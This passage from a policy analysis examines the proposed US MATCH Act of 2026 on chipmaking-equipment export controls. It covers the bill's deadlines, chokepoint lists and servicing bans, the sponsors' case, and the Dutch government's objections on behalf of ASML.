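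All three allies thus accepted some denial while it cost them little or their companies could sell elsewhere. The Netherlands and Japan also kept the right to set their own limits and let their companies repair machines in Chinese factories.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of Congress from both parties want to end that arrangement. Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on April 2, 2026, and Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced a companion bill on April 13. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced Baumgartner's bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

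The text of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets a timetable for bringing allied rules into line:

| Days after the bill becomes law | What the American government must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start talks with allies that make the equipment |
| 60 | Give Congress a list of the equipment and facilities that the bill covers |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies |
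| 150 | Control the equipment made in the United States, and certify for each ally that it has matched the controls or that diplomacy has failed |
| Up to 240 | Make that certification, if officials have used a one-time waiver |

The waiver needs the agreement of the defence and energy secretaries as well as the commerce and state departments. They must certify that the ally is already taking concrete steps to adopt equivalent controls.

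Allies would have to adopt two kinds of restriction. One would stop the sale and servicing of chokepoint equipment anywhere in China. The list of chokepoint equipment must include all immersion DUV machines, tools for etching at very low temperatures, and tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory. Other equipment belongs on the list if no country of concern (a category that includes China) can make enough to meet 75 percent of those countries' demand, at a quality that foreign chipmakers would accept.

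The other restriction applies to particular facilities and covers far more goods. It would stop shipments and servicing of almost any item that American export rules can reach. The facilities include every Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, every plant that belongs to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC (five of China's leading chip companies), and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. The restriction could cut off the Japanese parts that Shanghai Aishengna's new DUV machines depend on.

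If an ally doesn't act, the Commerce Department must itself impose the restrictions on the ally's companies. The bill gives the department power over foreign products with any American content, and over products with chips that American technology presumably helped to design or make. Nearly all modern machines contain such a chip.

The bill exempts existing factories in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern. The Samsung and SK Hynix plants would be exempt only from the nationwide ban, and only while their current owners keep them. New Korean plants in China would not be exempt. A separate clause preserves the Commerce Department's existing powers, so the Korean companies would still need any approvals the department requires today.

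By the tests used earlier to tell the strategies apart, the bill applies denial to China and coercion to the Netherlands and Japan. It demands nothing of China and offers it no way to have the restrictions lifted, as one would expect of denial. But it demands that the Netherlands and Japan adopt equivalent controls, and backs the demand with a deadline and a threat. If they comply, the commerce secretary may lift the American controls. If they later weaken their own, the department must restore the American controls within 60 days of officials finding that they have done so.

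Research on sanctions suggests that this attempt at coercion is more likely to work than pressure on Beijing would be, because the targets are allies and Washington has so far only threatened them. The Dutch have also given way before. But when a threat is public, a democratic government loses more by being seen to yield, and the Dutch government has now promised its voters that it will resist.

### The sponsors' case

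The bill's supporters argue that one country's controls achieve little if another country's companies fill the orders. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* identifies two gaps. Chinese companies get around restrictions on named firms by buying through subsidiaries and front companies, and allied companies sell and service equipment that American companies may not. Ricketts says this puts "American companies last".

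Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, complains that the United States has borne the costs of the controls while foreign suppliers could "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll" their own controls. His statement appears in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), published by the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner.

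The Joint Research Centre's trade data support the claim about backfilling, though they don't show how many of the extra European and Japanese machines could make advanced chips.

The complaint about free riding is weaker. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the bill, points out in both press releases that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one. He also says it is the third-largest American export to China, so American toolmakers still sell a great deal there. And the Netherlands has given up selling EUV machines to China, while no American company had a comparable product to withhold.

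The servicing gap is a better argument for the bill. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are. Both keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate the machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. ASML's machines print all of China's advanced chips, so Dutch engineers and parts help sustain the production that the controls are meant to limit.

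ChinaTalk writes that servicing in China brings allied companies as much as 25 percent of their income. That is too high for ASML this year, since its entire Chinese business, including new machines, is only about 20 percent of its revenue. The 25 percent figure may describe servicing worldwide.

Experts disagree about what would happen if the servicing stopped. Some told ChinaTalk that all the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the servicing engineers are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories or with local contractors. Parts would be a bigger problem, because the lasers in DUV machines wear out and usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply some replacement lasers, and an unofficial market already supplies other parts.

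In etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strong, a ban might mainly bring them more customers. In lithography, according to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. The sponsors' case is therefore strongest for ASML's and Nikon's machines and weakest for much of what Tokyo Electron sells.

### The Dutch objections

By the autumn, Dutch ministers had been lobbying against the bill for months. In June, NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that cabinet members were in Washington to discuss it for the second time in a short period.

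On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the Dutch parliament that the bill went "way too far". Stan, citing Reuters, reports that he said the bill could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage and would also hurt chip companies in other European countries, and that Europe must not fall behind in semiconductors. The government also opposed the bill's extraterritorial reach. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said, adding that if Congress passed the bill, the Dutch would ask the American administration not to enforce it.

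The same day, the Dutch parliament called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form" (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). A week later, Nieuws.nl described a letter from parliament to its American counterparts, an unusually direct approach to another country's legislature.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" while appearing with French President Emmanuel Macron in Paris on December 2, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that he then announced a direct appeal to Congress.

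Beijing has publicised the quarrel. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article from the Communist Party's main newspaper, reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, used a visit to Beijing on November 25 to criticise unilateral measures with extraterritorial effects. Berendsen said the Netherlands must make its own decisions about export controls. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, voiced serious concerns five days later. He wants allies to agree on controls through consultation.

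The Dutch have two complaints, one about money and one about authority. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, which seems to be roughly all of its annual business in China. ASML keeps a little over half of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so losing $9 billion of sales would reduce its gross profit by about $4.7 billion. If customers elsewhere bought a third of the machines, the loss would be closer to $3.1 billion.

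That would still be a high cost for one country, and China might retaliate against Dutch companies outside the chip industry. Whether the cost is too high depends on how much the extra delay is worth to the Netherlands, and neither side has published an estimate of that. If the bill stopped advanced chipmaking in China for several years, the benefit to all the allies could easily exceed a few billion dollars a year. If Chinese engineers kept the machines running, the Dutch would bear nearly the same cost for much less delay.

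The complaint about authority is harder to settle with money. The Netherlands has repeatedly tightened its controls when it could present them as its own decision. Under the MATCH Act it could still write its own rules, but only if they had the same practical effect as American ones. It would lose the right to decide later that the remaining delay no longer justified the cost. But Šefčovič's preference for consultation doesn't solve the problem the sponsors raise, because a supplier that is always free to refuse controls can undo the denial that other countries' controls achieve.

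ChinaTalk argues that American officials shouldn't exaggerate the damage to these alliances. It notes that the Netherlands and Japan already tacitly accept American rules to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries, and that they have put up with much worse from Washington, including threats to annex Greenland. It also argues that the bill threatens the interests of particular companies, whereas European leaders in 1982 considered the Soviet gas pipeline vital to their countries. Europe's governments may not accept that distinction. ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company, and The Hague Insider reported at the start of December that Brussels was considering retaliation.

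### Would the bill make the price fairer?

The Senate version describes diplomacy with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable way to win allies' cooperation. In the invented example, paying the ally about $0.7 billion to stay was a good bargain for the other countries. But the bill only directs officials to assess incentives and brief Congress on them. It doesn't name any incentives or fund them, while the penalties for refusing are specific and compulsory.

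The MATCH Act does more to address the danger that Washington will trade the controls away. ChinaTalk observes that no future president could unilaterally lift the restrictions on chipmaking equipment as part of a deal with Beijing. Allies would therefore have more reason to believe that the controls they sacrificed for would last. But an administration could still enforce the law loosely, and because the Act doesn't cover AI chips, Washington could keep allowing their sale to China while allies withheld the machines.

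Sjoerdsma's fallback plan depends on the same loose enforcement. If the administration agreed not to apply the law to ASML, the Netherlands would avoid the cost for now. But that agreement would also confirm that the president can still decide what happens to the controls, which is allies' reason to doubt that Washington will keep its side of the arrangement.

A denial campaign should ask every year how much delay its controls still cause, and this is where the bill is weakest. The Senate text would require officials to update the list of equipment annually, but not to estimate the remaining delay. The test of whether China can make comparable equipment also appears to apply as of the date the bill becomes law. If so, a tool could stay on the list after Chinese companies had learned to make it well. The restrictions have no expiry date, so an ally in the position of the invented example could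 still be bearing the cost long after year 5.

The timetable also creates a conflict between persuading allies and denying China the machines. Allies need time to change their laws, but Chinese factories can use the same 150 days to buy equipment. Congress recognised the problem, since the waiver for another 90 days requires officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. A shorter deadline would let fewer machines through but give allies more reason to feel bullied.

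### Where the bill stands

In December 2026 supporters were trying to attach the bill to Congress's annual defence act. Faisal reports that negotiators had softened the rules on servicing, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. How much this helps depends on who decides whether to grant permission. The Senate text had also provided for licences, but with a policy of refusing them.

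Republican Senator Jim Banks said the export control measures, including Ricketts's, were "baked into" the defence bill, in remarks his office released on December 6, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). However, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8 that Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be delayed until the following year if Congress couldn't amend it in time. Gallego still expected enough support to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China.

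According to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026), Sjoerdsma cut short an official trip to the Gulf to lobby against the bill in Washington, where talks were planned for December 9 and 10. As of December 8, Congress had not passed the bill, and ASML could still service its machines in China under Dutch rules.
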